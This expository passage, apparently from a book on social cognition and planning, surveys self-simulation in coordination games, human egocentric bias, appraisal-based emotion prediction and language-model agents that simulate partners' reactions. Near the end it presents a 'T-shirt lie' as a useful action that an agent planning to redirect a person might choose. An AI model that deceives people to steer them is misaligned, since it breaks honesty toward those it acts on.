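The method adds no weights to the network, but the adjustments at every turn make training take longer. The games also suited the method because the players had the same abilities and had learned under the same rules. In the ingredients game, the self-simulating agent started from a network trained the same way as one of its opponents' networks. Raileanu and colleagues leave partners who are unlike the agent, and partners it has never met, to future work.

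### Starting from oneself and moving away

Before an agent can model others, it may need to work out which moving things in a scene are agents. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) proposes treating something as an agent if a variation on the observer's own decision-making predicts that thing's behavior well.

The system starts as a copy of a trained agent, with one network that encodes what it sees, one that predicts the result of each action, and one that values the results. It then watches another agent and predicts the next state of the world, s′, from the current one, s:

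p*(s′ | s) = Σ P(aᵢ) × q(s′ | s, aᵢ)

P(aᵢ) is the softmax probability that the observed agent takes action aᵢ, given how the copied network values the results, and q(s′ | s, aᵢ) is the predicted outcome of that action. Training reduces the gap between p* and what happens next. It also penalizes moving the weights away from the original agent's and spreading the prediction evenly over many actions. The observer therefore starts with its own values and departs from them only as far as the evidence supports.

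Kuhn and colleagues tried this in one experiment, on a 15 × 15 grid. The observer had already learned to collect food. It watched a target agent that had learned to walk to the lower-left edge, and a decoy that wandered at random. After 35 episodes, the observer could do the edge task far better than a random walker and nearly as well as the target, so it had learned to ignore the decoy. But Kuhn and colleagues didn't compare it with a system that started from random weights, so it is unclear how much starting from the observer's own weights helped. The observer and target also had the same architecture, and Kuhn and colleagues haven't tested how quickly the method fails as the two become less alike.

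### When the partner is a person

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested how well an agent built to work with itself works with a different partner. In their simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it, and each delivery earns both of them 20 points. Some of the five kitchens are so narrow that the cooks bump into each other, and in others they have to divide the work.

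Agents commonly learn such games by self-play, practicing with copies of themselves. A self-play agent learns the best response to a partner who plays exactly as it does, so it has the same assumption built in, even though it does not simulate its partner at each step.

In a competitive game, an agent can fairly safely assume that the other player will make the best move. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent plans for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, then gets 7 because the opponent blunders. In a shared task, a blunder hurts both players, so an agent that counts on its partner's best move to earn 8 points may end up with 1.

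They recruited 60 people online and gave each person one kind of partner for all five kitchens. Some played with a self-play agent, some with an agent trained in a small population of other agents, and the rest with an agent trained alongside a model of human play. This model was a network that had learned to copy people's moves from about eight recorded games per kitchen. The agent trained with the human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Over all the kitchens, it scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01). However, the researchers had left out 41 games, many of them because the person seemed to be testing or obstructing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the difference fell just short of significance (p = .06).

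The self-play agents also predicted people's moves badly. In one kitchen that Carroll and colleagues describe, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for the person to collect a soup from it, while the person was filling the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it expected everyone to walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

The closest thing to explicit self-simulation in the study was a planning program. It computed the best joint plan for both cooks, made its own first move, and then replanned based on what its partner did. Every plan relied on the partner carrying out the other half. The program did very well with a copy of itself, but its score dropped drastically with a simulated human, largely because its plans relied on efficient movement and the simulated human was much slower.

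### Similar agents with different habits

Self-play agents also fail with each other, so the difference between a neural network and a person cannot be the whole explanation. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired self-play agents with twins, meaning agents trained by the same method in the same kitchen from a different random starting point. The last column shows an agent they trained differently, also paired with its own twins.

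| Kitchen | Self-play agent with its own copy | Self-play agent with a twin | Agent of Kang and colleagues with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 160 |

The twins have the same goal, the same information and the same learning method, so the usual corrections would change nothing. They differ only in the direction they habitually walk around the ring. Either direction works equally well if both cooks choose it, and each agent settled on one by chance. Self-simulation can't reveal which of several equally good solutions someone else has adopted. Two people meeting in a corridor have the same problem when they both step to the same side.

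Kang and colleagues dealt with this problem by varying the practice partners. They penalized the partners for going near certain states of the game, so the partners had to find other ways of doing the job. The main agent then had to learn to work with all of them. In a study with 40 people, it scored higher than competing agents in all five kitchens.

### What varied practice changed

In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, the agent that trained with a human model may have done better because the model resembled people, or merely because the model was less predictable than a copy of the agent and exposed it to more situations. The researchers thought the second explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

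Later work gives this idea a good deal of support. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved a beginner, half-trained and fully trained version of each. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96 versions. In games with 114 people, this agent delivered significantly more soups than a self-play agent, and more than an agent trained with a model of human play. People also preferred it as a partner. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the agent trained with the human model, because that model had learned from less data than Carroll and colleagues used.

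The agent needed to practice with the beginners too, because practicing only with experts didn't teach it to work with partners who were still learning. When paired with a simulated human, it averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 if it had practiced only with fully trained partners. When paired with partners that moved at random, it averaged 8.6, compared with 1.0 if it hadn't practiced with beginners.

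The self-play agent also fails to adapt when a partner takes over its usual job. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with partners that did only part of the work. When the partner filled the pot but never started it cooking, the self-play agent fetched a dish about 22 times per game but never started the pot, so no soup was cooked. When the partner only served, the self-play agent put no onions in the pot, while an agent trained with a more varied population put in about five per game.

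Practicing with partners who vary in skill and habit doesn't prepare an agent for differences in what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues ignored this and added onions to the tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. All its practice partners had aimed for the highest-scoring soup, so it had no practice with people who have other preferences.

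Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training one agent in many kitchens, which might force self-play agents to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) did this with randomly generated kitchens. In games with 80 people, the resulting agent scored higher than the one trained on varied partners, although only the other agent had trained in the test kitchens. It scored below a third method that adds random moves to the partner's play, but people found it the least frustrating partner and the best at adapting to them. Practice with copies of oneself can therefore teach ways of cooperating that carry over to other people, if the situations vary enough.

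Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that self-play agents trained across many kitchens still had private habits, and differed over which way to walk. In a simpler game where two players have to meet at the same goal, a self-play agent trained across many layouts was tested with a new partner in a new layout. It earned about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners. The researchers' own agent, trained with varied kitchens and partners, scored highest with 73 people in two kitchens it had never trained in. It also learned to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on the partner's next move, and its internal state came to reflect the partner's skill. Rather than treat its partner as a copy of itself, it put its onion in the nearest pot when the partner was well trained,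 but where it would complete at least one soup when the partner was a beginner.

### Projection in people

People have more varied practice with others than any of these agents, yet they still rely too much on themselves as the model when predicting what others will do. A 2026 audit of how language models negotiate found the same error.

In 2004, the psychologist Nicholas Epley and three colleagues proposed that people estimate someone else's view by starting from their own and adjusting it in steps until the answer seems plausible, and that they tend to stop too early. Participants judged how other people would perceive things, such as whether an ambiguous message would sound sarcastic. They took longer to answer that someone would see a thing differently than they did than to answer that the person would see it the same way. Time pressure made their judgments more self-centered, and incentives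 for accuracy made them less so. These results are consistent with the idea that adjustment takes effort and people can stop partway.

Another experiment from the same year, by Epley, Carey Morewedge and Boaz Keysar, tracked the eye movements of children and adults as they followed spoken instructions about objects, some of which the speaker couldn't see. Children and adults were equally quick to look at the object that fitted the instruction from their own point of view, but adults were faster to correct themselves and look at the one the speaker meant. This suggests that growing up improves people's ability to correct a self-centred first interpretation more than their ability to avoid it.

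Adjusting too little can reverse a prediction. Suppose the true chance that Maya has heard about the swap is 0.2. The observer, who knows about it, starts from 1 and adjusts only halfway, to 0.6. The true chance that she opens the left cupboard is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73. The observer calculates it as 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.42, predicts that she will open the right-hand cupboard, and would be wrong on 73% of such mornings.

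Trying harder to see things from the other person's side was not a reliable remedy in 25 experiments that Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Epley published in 2018 as *Perspective Mistaking*. They asked some participants to take another person's perspective, then measured how accurately participants read emotions from faces and postures, told real smiles from fake ones, detected lies, or predicted their spouse's preferences. Most people asked beforehand expected the instruction to help, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. If anything, it slightly reduced accuracy, and it sometimes made people more confident.

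The instruction made people rely less on their own view, but what they replaced it with was no more accurate. An agent that uses self-simulation therefore needs to find out the other person's goal or knowledge, as well as remove its own from the inputs. In the final experiment, participants who learned the other person's views in conversation became more accurate, while those who only imagined them did not. Imagining feels like learning about the other person even when it supplies no new information.

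### Correcting, learning or asking

If the planner knows the differences, correcting for them is the easiest choice. The observer who remembers that Maya was out last night can change one input and run the policy again. This works for differences in what people have seen, and often for differences in where they are standing. It works less well for tastes, which are harder to observe, and it doesn't help with habits like the cooks' preferred direction.

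Those cases call for a separate model learned from the partner's behavior, which requires data and introduces its own errors. Carroll and colleagues' planning program did well when it had an exact model of its simulated partner. With a model learned from different games, it often got stuck in loops with the partner and earned little or nothing. The program treated its model's predictions as certain, so even modest errors could be disastrous.

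A planner with only a little data can combine the two by treating its self-simulation as if it were worth a certain number of observations, k:

P(left) = (k × self-simulated P(left) + times she opened left) / (k + times observed)

Suppose the observer wrongly assumes that Maya knows about the swap, so self-simulation gives a probability of 0.12 that she will open the left cupboard, and sets k at 4. After she opens the left cupboard on six mornings out of six, the estimate is (0.48 + 6) / 10 = 0.65. A larger k makes sense for people who resemble the observer, and a smaller one for strangers.

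Asking Maya is often quicker than either. If the observer knew whether she had heard about the swap, the prediction would be right 88% of the time instead of 73%, so asking is worthwhile if that 15-point gain outweighs the drawbacks of asking. The wording matters, because asking "Did you hear that someone swapped the cupboards?" would inform her of the swap and change what she does. The observer can instead ask "Where do we keep the tea?", which reveals what she believes without correcting it.

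## Predicting what someone will feel

Maya wants tea, hasn't heard about the swap, and opens the left cupboard to find coffee. She will probably feel disappointed and a little surprised. An observer can predict this because the partner model already contains what she wants and expects, and her feeling depends on how the contents of the cupboard compare with both. Grace needs such predictions to spare Harold a disappointment. They also help predict behaviour, since someone who feels cheated acts differently from someone who feels lucky.

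### Appraisal theory

An appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event against their wishes and expectations. According to appraisal theory, which the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus developed in the 1960s, emotions follow from appraisals, so two people can feel differently about the same event. Versions of the theory list different appraisals, but most include whether the event helps or hinders the person's goals, how likely it seemed beforehand, who caused it, and whether the person could have influenced it.

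The answers determine which emotion follows. Maya is likely to be disappointed if she finds coffee and blames nobody, angry if she blames a flatmate for moving the tea, and regretful if she remembers moving it herself.

To predict what someone will feel, an observer has to appraise the event from that person's point of view. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, call this third-person appraisal and describe two ways it can go wrong. The observer may be mistaken about what the person believed or wanted. If Bob wrongly thinks Sally already knew about her glowing performance review, he won't expect it to surprise her. The observer may also consider the wrong features of the event, for example by applying his own culture's norms to someone from another culture.

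In earlier experiments, Ong and colleagues asked people how someone would feel after a gamble. The answers depended on the amount won and on the prediction error, the difference between what the gambler won and what she could expect to win. People thought that falling short of the expected amount would affect her more than exceeding it by the same margin, and that narrowly missing a better prize would make her feel worse. But the gambler had no partner and made no choice that revealed her values, so the experiments could not cover feelings such as guilt, gratitude or envy.

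### A model for "Split or Steal"

The British game show *Golden Balls* ends with a game that produces all three. Two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never earns a player less than splitting, yet players split about half the time. Before choosing, they negotiate in front of a studio audience and usually promise to split.

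In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) built a three-part model of how observers predict what a player will feel when the choices are revealed.

The first part uses inverse planning to infer what the player values and expects from his choice. It assumes that an outcome has this utility for him:

U(a₁, a₂) = w_money × v(money won − m₀) − w_ahead × v(lead over the opponent) − w_behind × v(gap behind the opponent)

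Here a₁ is the player's choice and a₂ is the opponent's. The weights w, between 0 and 1, measure how much the player cares about each thing, and m₀ is what he expected to win before he learned the size of the pot. The function v is a logarithm that keeps the sign of its input, so each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. The two fairness terms come from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that people dislike ending up behind others and, to some extent, ahead of them.

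The player averages this utility over what he thinks the opponent might do. Then he adds the value of the reputation that his choice will earn him:

R(a₁) = −r_money × v(pot × ŵ_money) + r_ahead × v(pot × ŵ_ahead) + r_behind × v(pot × ŵ_behind)

The weights r measure how much he cares about each part of his reputation, and each ŵ is the value of w that the audience would infer from his choice. So he applies inverse planning to his own choice, as the audience would. He wants to seem uninterested in money, considerate, and hard to take advantage of.

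The model assumes softmax choice with β = 2 and uses Bayes' rule to infer a player's motives and beliefs from his choice. When a player split rather than stole, both the model and human observers inferred that he cared less about money and about coming out behind, cared more about not taking advantage of the opponent, and was more confident that the opponent would split.

The second part computes the appraisals. Leaving out some rescaling, there are four kinds:

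| Appraisal | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Achieved utility | U(a₁, a₂) |
| Prediction error | U(a₁, a₂) − EU(a₁) |
| Opponent counterfactual: what if the opponent had chosen differently? | P(opponent's other choice) × [U(a₁, other) − U(a₁, a₂)] |
| Own counterfactual: what if I had chosen differently? | P(own other choice, knowing a₂) × [U(other, a₂) − U(a₁, a₂)] |

The model computes all four appraisals separately for money, for being ahead and for being behind. Reputation depends only on the player's own choice, so each of its three terms has only an achieved utility and a counterfactual about that choice. A final appraisal measures how unexpected the opponent's choice was, bringing the total to 19 appraisals.

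The third part turns the appraisals into intensities, from 0 to 1, for 20 emotions, including joy, relief, guilt, envy and contempt. For each emotion, the model takes a weighted sum of the appraisals and squeezes it into that range. Houlihan and colleagues learned these weights from the predictions of 554 people instead of defining each emotion themselves. Their method sets a weight to zero unless the data support it. The fitted weights imply, for example, that a player feels more gratitude when he wins more than he expected and when the opponent could have exploited him but didn't.

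### One game worked through

Suppose the pot is $100 and Arthur splits, believing that his opponent, Bella, will split with probability 0.7. He expects 0.7 × $50 + 0.3 × $0 = $35. In plain dollars, without the logarithm or the personal weights, his appraisals are:

| | Bella splits | Bella steals |
|---|---|---|
| Money won | 50 | 0 |
| Prediction error | 50 − 35 = +15 | 0 − 35 = −35 |
| Opponent counterfactual | 0.3 × (0 − 50) = −15 | 0.7 × (50 − 0) = +35 |
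| Own counterfactual, before weighting | 100 − 50 = +50 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Prediction error for being behind | 0 − (−30) = +30 | −100 − (−30) = −70 |

If Bella splits, Arthur wins more than he expected, and she could have left him with nothing, so he feels joy, relief and gratitude. He could have won another $50 by stealing, but the model multiplies that $50 by the probability that he would have stolen had he known her choice. That probability is small if he cares about fairness.

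If Bella steals, Arthur loses the $35 he was counting on, and she could have prevented it. He would feel disappointment, envy and contempt. The last row explains the envy. Arthur had a 0.3 chance of ending up $100 behind Bella, so he expected to be $30 behind on average, and he is now $100 behind. His own counterfactual for money is zero, because stealing would also have earned him nothing.

How Arthur feels depends on what he expected as much as on the money. If he had been 95% sure that Bella would split, he would have expected $47.50. He would then get only $2.50 more than he expected if she split, and $47.50 less if she stole.

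In plain dollars, the opponent counterfactual is the prediction error with its sign reversed, so it adds no information. The two differ in the full model because the model averages utilities on a logarithmic scale. The full model also sets m₀ at around $1,000, so even a $50 share would count as a large shortfall. The example therefore shows the direction of the appraisals better than their size.

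### What the social preferences add

To test the model, Houlihan and colleagues gave 1,512 new observers a photograph and a short description of each player, such as "Software engineer at Google", along with the pot and both choices. The observers rated how strongly the player would feel each emotion. The model's predictions closely matched their ratings, with a concordance of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match in both pattern and scale. But for these players, the model started from other observers' ratings of what each one valued and expected, so the result is stronger evidence for the model's last two parts than for its first.

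| Version | Agreement with observers | Agreement on how players differ |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Without inverse planning | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Money only | 0.66 | 0.12 |

The money-only version could not reproduce predictions of envy, guilt, gratitude or respect. More surprisingly, it also did poorly on joy. Observers expected a player who split and took half the pot to be about as happy as one who stole and took all of it, and a model based only on money can't produce that result. But this version kept only two of the 19 appraisals, so it also lacked the counterfactuals about money, which may account for some of the drop from 0.85 to 0.66.

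The right-hand column is more important for a planner who knows the person. It measures how well each model predicted the difference between what observers expected of a particular player and what they expected of a player they knew nothing about. For instance, observers thought the software engineer cared more than a city council member about not coming out behind, and expected him to feel more envy if his opponent stole from him. The full model captured part of this variation, and the other two captured almost none. So a model can predict the typical reaction fairly well and still miss nearly all the differences between people.

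### What observers predict and what people feel

All these figures compare the model with observers. Houlihan and colleagues did not ask the players what they felt. Their stated aim was to describe people's intuitive theory of emotion, whether or not it is correct. A planner who used the model would learn what bystanders expect Arthur to feel.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests how far the two can diverge. In *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022) showed 93 people 88 silent five-second clips of real players learning the result, and asked them to guess what both players had chosen. Participants were right 36.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They did best when both players had split (54.1%). When both had stolen, participants were right only 15.9% of the time and usually guessed that both had split.

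These errors were systematic. The researchers could predict them by comparing the emotions one group of people expected for each result with the emotions another group saw in the clips. Players who stole and ended up with nothing did not look the way people expected them to feel. They may have been less upset than people expect, or they may have been hiding their feelings from the audience. The study can't show which explanation is right because it has no record of what the players felt.

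Research that asks people about their own appraisals and emotions suggests that appraisals only partly predict what someone will feel. Klaus Scherer and Ben Meuleman reported in 2013 that a program given people's ratings of 25 appraisals picked the emotion they said they had felt, from a list of 14, for 51% of 6,000 real events. Picking at random would succeed about 7% of the time.

Observers are usually better at telling whether a feeling is good or bad than at identifying the specific feeling. In *How accurately can other people infer your thoughts*, a comparison of British and Mediterranean observers, the observers could tell whether someone was thinking of something positive or negative, but could not tell pride from excitement or shame from guilt.

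For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) asked a thousand people to describe a recent emotional event and record their own appraisals and emotions. For 500 of the stories, five strangers each read the account and judged what the writer had felt. Writers who reported positive feelings named 4.1 of them on average, while readers who saw positive feelings named 3.4. Readers also rated negative feelings as slightly less intense and tended to overestimate how urgent the situation was. Errors about individual writers can be larger than these averages show. The results suggest that outsiders tend to predict simpler feelings than people experience, and that a planner should expect mixed feelings more often than an observer would.

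### Working back from a displayed emotion

A displayed emotion is also evidence about what someone wants. If Sally opens a present and looks both surprised and happy, she probably wanted it and didn't expect it. Researchers call this reverse appraisal, and it is Bayes' rule applied to the forward model:

P(beliefs, desires | emotion, event) ∝ P(emotion | event, beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

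de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014), in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, tested whether people reason this way. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In the first experiment, 40 people played 25 rounds against Ethan, a computer-animated character. Ethan always played tit-for-tat, except that he opened by defecting.

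The two versions of Ethan differed only in their facial expressions. One smiled when he and the player both cooperated and looked regretful after exploiting the player, and the other did the reverse. People cooperated in 45% of rounds with the first and in 24% with the second. The effect of a smile therefore depended on the result it followed. Players took it to mean that Ethan liked that result, and they inferred his goals from this.

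In a second experiment, 926 people imagined playing against Ethan and rated from 1 to 7 how likely he was to cooperate next time. After he exploited them, the average rating was 3.2 if he showed no reaction, 4.6 with a regretful face, 5.0 with the written message "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it", and 5.2 with both the face and the message. The message states Ethan's appraisals without naming an emotion, so the appraisals alone were enough to change what people expected.

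An invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that after Ethan defects, you think there is a 0.3 chance that he would prefer to cooperate. He shows regret half the time if he would prefer to cooperate, and one time in ten if he wouldn't. Seeing regret then raises the probability to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.07) = 0.68. In the experiment, a smile after exploiting someone had no significant effect, and de Melo and colleagues suggest that it added nothing to what the defection had already revealed. In the calculation, that would mean Ethan was about equally likely to smile whether or not he would prefer to cooperate.

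In two further experiments, people answered questions about how they thought Ethan had appraised the result. They took his anger to mean that he disliked the result and blamed them for it, and his regret to mean that he blamed himself. These perceptions statistically accounted for much of the effect of his expressions on what people expected or did. But people answered the questions before they decided or predicted anything, so the questions may have prompted some of the reasoning.

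Ethan's face was also easier to read than most. A separate group had confirmed that each of his expressions looked like the intended emotion, whereas people watching the real players on *Golden Balls* could barely tell who had won money. Real people can also fake their expressions, which matters most when they want the planner to misread them.

Later work extends the idea. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* combines a player's moves and expressions to estimate how much the player cares about the other player's payoff. In *Emotion expression and cooperation under collective risks*, partners' expressions changed how people behaved in a group dilemma. The researchers expected the expressions to signal how much the partners were demanding.

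### Language models as emotion predictors

The "Split or Steal" model works because the game has only a few possible outcomes, each with a monetary value. Most situations have many possible outcomes and no such values, which Houlihan and colleagues name as the main obstacle to extending their method. A language model can instead start from an ordinary description of the situation that includes the person's needs and expectations in words.

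Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) tested this systematically in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*. In one of their stories, Amy is applying to two colleges. The researchers varied which one she wants to attend, whether she thinks she can influence the decision, and which one accepts her, then asked what she feels. They also gave the emotion and asked for the missing goal, belief or result. They put the resulting 1,280 questions to 567 people and three models, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

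When the stories varied goals and control, a typical person chose the same emotion as the majority 64% of the time, and Claude did so 62% of the time, with four options to choose from. When the stories varied safety and expectedness and the question was which result had occurred, Claude agreed with the majority 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a typical person. Because answers were scored by agreement with the majority, Claude's higher score doesn't show that it judges feelings better than people do. A system that always gave the most common human answer would score 100% even if most people were wrong about Amy.

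The experiment also tested appraisal theory as a simple lookup table, in which the researchers had assigned an emotion to each combination of appraisals in advance. For example, someone facing an outcome that was unsafe but expected should feel resigned. In the stories about safety and expectedness, these labels matched people's choices only 41% of the time, while people agreed with each other 69% of the time. Two appraisals were evidently not enough to predict what people would expect someone to feel.

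*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) scored language models against labels from appraisal theory in stories based on the prisoner's dilemma. The models linked unfairness to anger, as the theory does, but gave some appraisals more weight than others. Since people's own judgments can differ from such labels, a model that disagrees with the theory may still be right about people.

CAREBench uses a better answer key because the person who lived through the event supplied it. Sun and colleagues gave the stories to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The stronger models matched or beat human readers on some tasks. They did less well at identifying positive emotions and explaining how the writer had appraised the event. But the explanation scores measure how closely the model's text resembles the writer's, so a sound explanation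 in different words could lose marks.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the models' predictions responded to changes in the appraisals. Suppose a woman writes that she lost her job, and explains separately that she had wanted to leave anyway. A reader who sees only the story might assume that she had wanted to stay. In cases where the two disagreed like this, the researchers replaced the writer's explanation with a reader's and checked whether the model's predictions moved in the direction that the two people's ratings implied. The models that predicted emotions best did not always respond best to the change. Some of them may have relied on associations, such as between job loss and sadness.

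This is the same weakness for planning that Grace's record of past lunches had. A planner deciding whether to warn someone that her job is at risk needs to know how changing her expectations would change her feelings.

The models also failed to reproduce the variety of human judgments. Five readers of the same story often appraised it differently. Sun and colleagues tried to reproduce this variation by sampling repeatedly from a model, describing each reader's background and personality to it, and supplying the readers' reasoning. They conclude that current models lack the mechanisms to capture these differences. A planner who asks a language model how someone will take bad news may therefore get a plausible average reaction, with too little warning that this person might feel very differently.

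## Choosing an action by simulating the reaction to it

A planner that can predict what Maya will do and feel still has to choose its own action. It proposes several actions, simulates her reaction to each, scores the results and chooses one. It then observes how Maya actually reacts, updates the partner model and repeats the process.

Suppose the observer hears Maya coming to make tea. The tea is now on the right, and there is still a 0.2 chance that she has heard about the swap. The observer thinks of three actions: say nothing, tell her where the tea is, or quickly swap the contents back. Finding coffee first would cost 5 in disappointment. Telling her something she already knows would irritate her, at a cost of 1, and swapping the contents back would cost the observer 1 in effort. With the same predictions as before (β = 2), the scores are:

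| Action | Chance that she finds coffee first | Other expected cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0.73 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Tell her where the tea is | 0.12 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Swap the contents back | 0.27 | 1 | −2.4 |

Swapping the contents back works only if Maya hasn't heard about the swap. If she has, she will go to the right-hand cupboard, which will no longer hold what she wants. Telling her is best here, but saying nothing would be better if the observer thought the chance that she already knew was above about 0.79.

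The simulation also has to cover how Maya interprets the remark. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) splits every action into a physical part, such as the words spoken, and a mental part, what the speaker means by them. "Leave now", for example, can be an order or a joke. Both parts affect the listener's next state of mind, but only the physical part directly affects the objects in the room. Maya could take the observer's remark about the tea as a favour or as a complaint that she never reads the group chat, and the two interpretations would get different scores.

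### Why finding an action is harder than predicting one

An observer making a prediction runs the model forward from the present situation to find out what is likely to happen. Ho and colleagues point out that planners usually want something that is unlikely to happen unless they act. Harold will not walk south unprompted, and most things Grace could say would leave him walking north, so she may have to simulate many actions before finding one that would turn him south.

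The number of possibilities also grows quickly with the length of the conversation. If Grace has ten possible remarks at each turn and Harold has five possible replies, one exchange can go 50 ways and three exchanges can go 125,000 ways. She has to discard nearly all of them without simulating them.

Ho and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. In prioritized memory, people store actions so that those suited to the present goal and setting come to mind first. In value-guided construal, the planner builds a model for the occasion that includes only what matters to the goal. Grace can ignore Harold's taste in music and the state of his marriage. She can also start from the beliefs and desires that would send him south, and look only for actions that would produce one of them. If she has to redirect him every day, she will eventually do it out of habit, without planning.

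Simplifying the model can also remove something important. If Grace leaves Luke out of her model, announcing where the truck is scores 9.5 and the T-shirt lie scores 7.0, so she makes the announcement and Luke finds out. Shortening the list of candidate actions can exclude the best one, however carefully the rest are scored. An agent that uses a language model to propose actions may mostly get what people commonly say in such a situation, so it could miss the T-shirt lie, which is useful partly because it is uncommon.

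### Planning to make someone feel something

Chen, Houlihan and colleagues (2024), in *Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind*, tested whether a model built only to predict emotions could also choose how to cause them. They took the emotion model for the game "Split or Steal" and ran it on each possible intervention, meaning each change that a planner could make to the game. The planner then chose by softmax:

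P(I) = exp(β × E[e | I]) / Σ exp(β × E[e | I′])

Here, I is an intervention, and E[e | I] is the average intensity, from 0 to 1, that the model predicts for the target emotion e after that intervention. The sum is over all available interventions. Chen and colleagues did not retrain the emotion model for the new task.

Suppose that Arthur split, Bella stole, and the planner may change one player's choice or leave the game alone. With β = 5 and some invented predictions for Arthur's feelings:

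| Intervention | Predicted joy | Chance of choosing it for joy | Predicted guilt | Chance of choosing it for guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the game alone | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Make Arthur steal | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Make Bella split | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

For joy, exp(5 × 0.70) is 33.1, against 1.6 and 2.1 for the other two options, so the planner nearly always makes Bella split. For guilt, no option is very good, because Arthur would feel guiltiest if he had stolen from Bella when she split, and that takes two changes. The planner still favors the best available option, but less consistently.

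In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues recruited 300 people and gave them this task with 20 target emotions and all four possible results of the game. They fitted β to the answers. The model's probability of choosing each intervention correlated at r = 0.86 with the share of people who chose it. The correlation was 0.46 for a version that considered only money. It was only 0.12 for a version that ignored the target emotion and picked interventions by how common they were overall, so people were adapting their choices to the emotion.

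In the second experiment, 250 people designed a whole game to produce a given emotion. They set both players' choices, made the pot small (about $100) or large (over $60,000), and decided whether the game took place on television or anonymously by text. Chen and colleagues kept β at its earlier value. The model's predictions of the players' choices had a correlation of 0.78 with people's designs, compared with 0.16 for the money-only version and 0.40 for the version that ignored the emotion. Chen and colleagues made no predictions about the choice between television and text because the emotion model had learned only from the televised game.

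The model did not reproduce people's choices of pot size. People almost always made the pot large, but for some emotions the model gave the two sizes nearly equal probability. It predicted that pot size would barely affect these emotions, and softmax gives similar probabilities to options with similar predictions. If the predicted intensity were 0.62 with a large pot and 0.60 with a small one, a planner with β = 5 would choose the large pot only 52% of the time, while one that always took the better option would choose it every time. The fault could therefore lie in the choice rule as well as in the emotion model, and Chen and colleagues leave this open. A planner designed to get results rather than to imitate people has no reason to use softmax at this step unless it also needs to explore.

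These correlations show that the model plans as people do, but not that the plans would work, because nobody tried one on a real player and asked how he felt. Participants could also rewrite a player's decision directly, which no real planner can do. Chen and colleagues concede that an emotion predictor that doesn't explicitly represent beliefs or desires might have produced the same results. They suggest testing this by letting people change a player's beliefs or desires.

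The planner also handles only one emotion at a time. Someone comforting a friend usually cares about several, and would reject a plan that made the friend feel both joy and guilt. Planning for several at once would require a model of how the emotions vary together.

### Language-model agents that look ahead

In conversation, the possible actions are sentences, and there are too many to list. Zhou and colleagues avoid searching through most of them with a method called Foresee and Act. An agent drafts its next remark, and a second language model, the social world model, predicts the next social state, including what the other person will think and do. The agent then uses the prediction to rewrite its draft. In the experiments, it did this once per turn and looked only one step ahead.

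They tested it on SOTOPIA, a platform where two language-model agents play characters with private goals and are each scored from 0 to 10 on how well they achieve those goals. Each agent played 100 simulations from the platform's hard set, always with GPT-4o as its partner. Four models (o3, o1, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick) each served as the agent and as the social world model. Most pairings scored higher than the agent alone, by up to 18%, but some did not. Llama 4 Maverick did worse when o1 supplied the predictions, although o1's predictions helped other agents, so the benefit also depends on how well the agent uses a prediction.

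Acting well and predicting well turned out to be different skills. As agents on their own, GPT-4.1 scored 6.01 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.52, but agents did about equally well with either one as their social world model (6.34 and 6.36).

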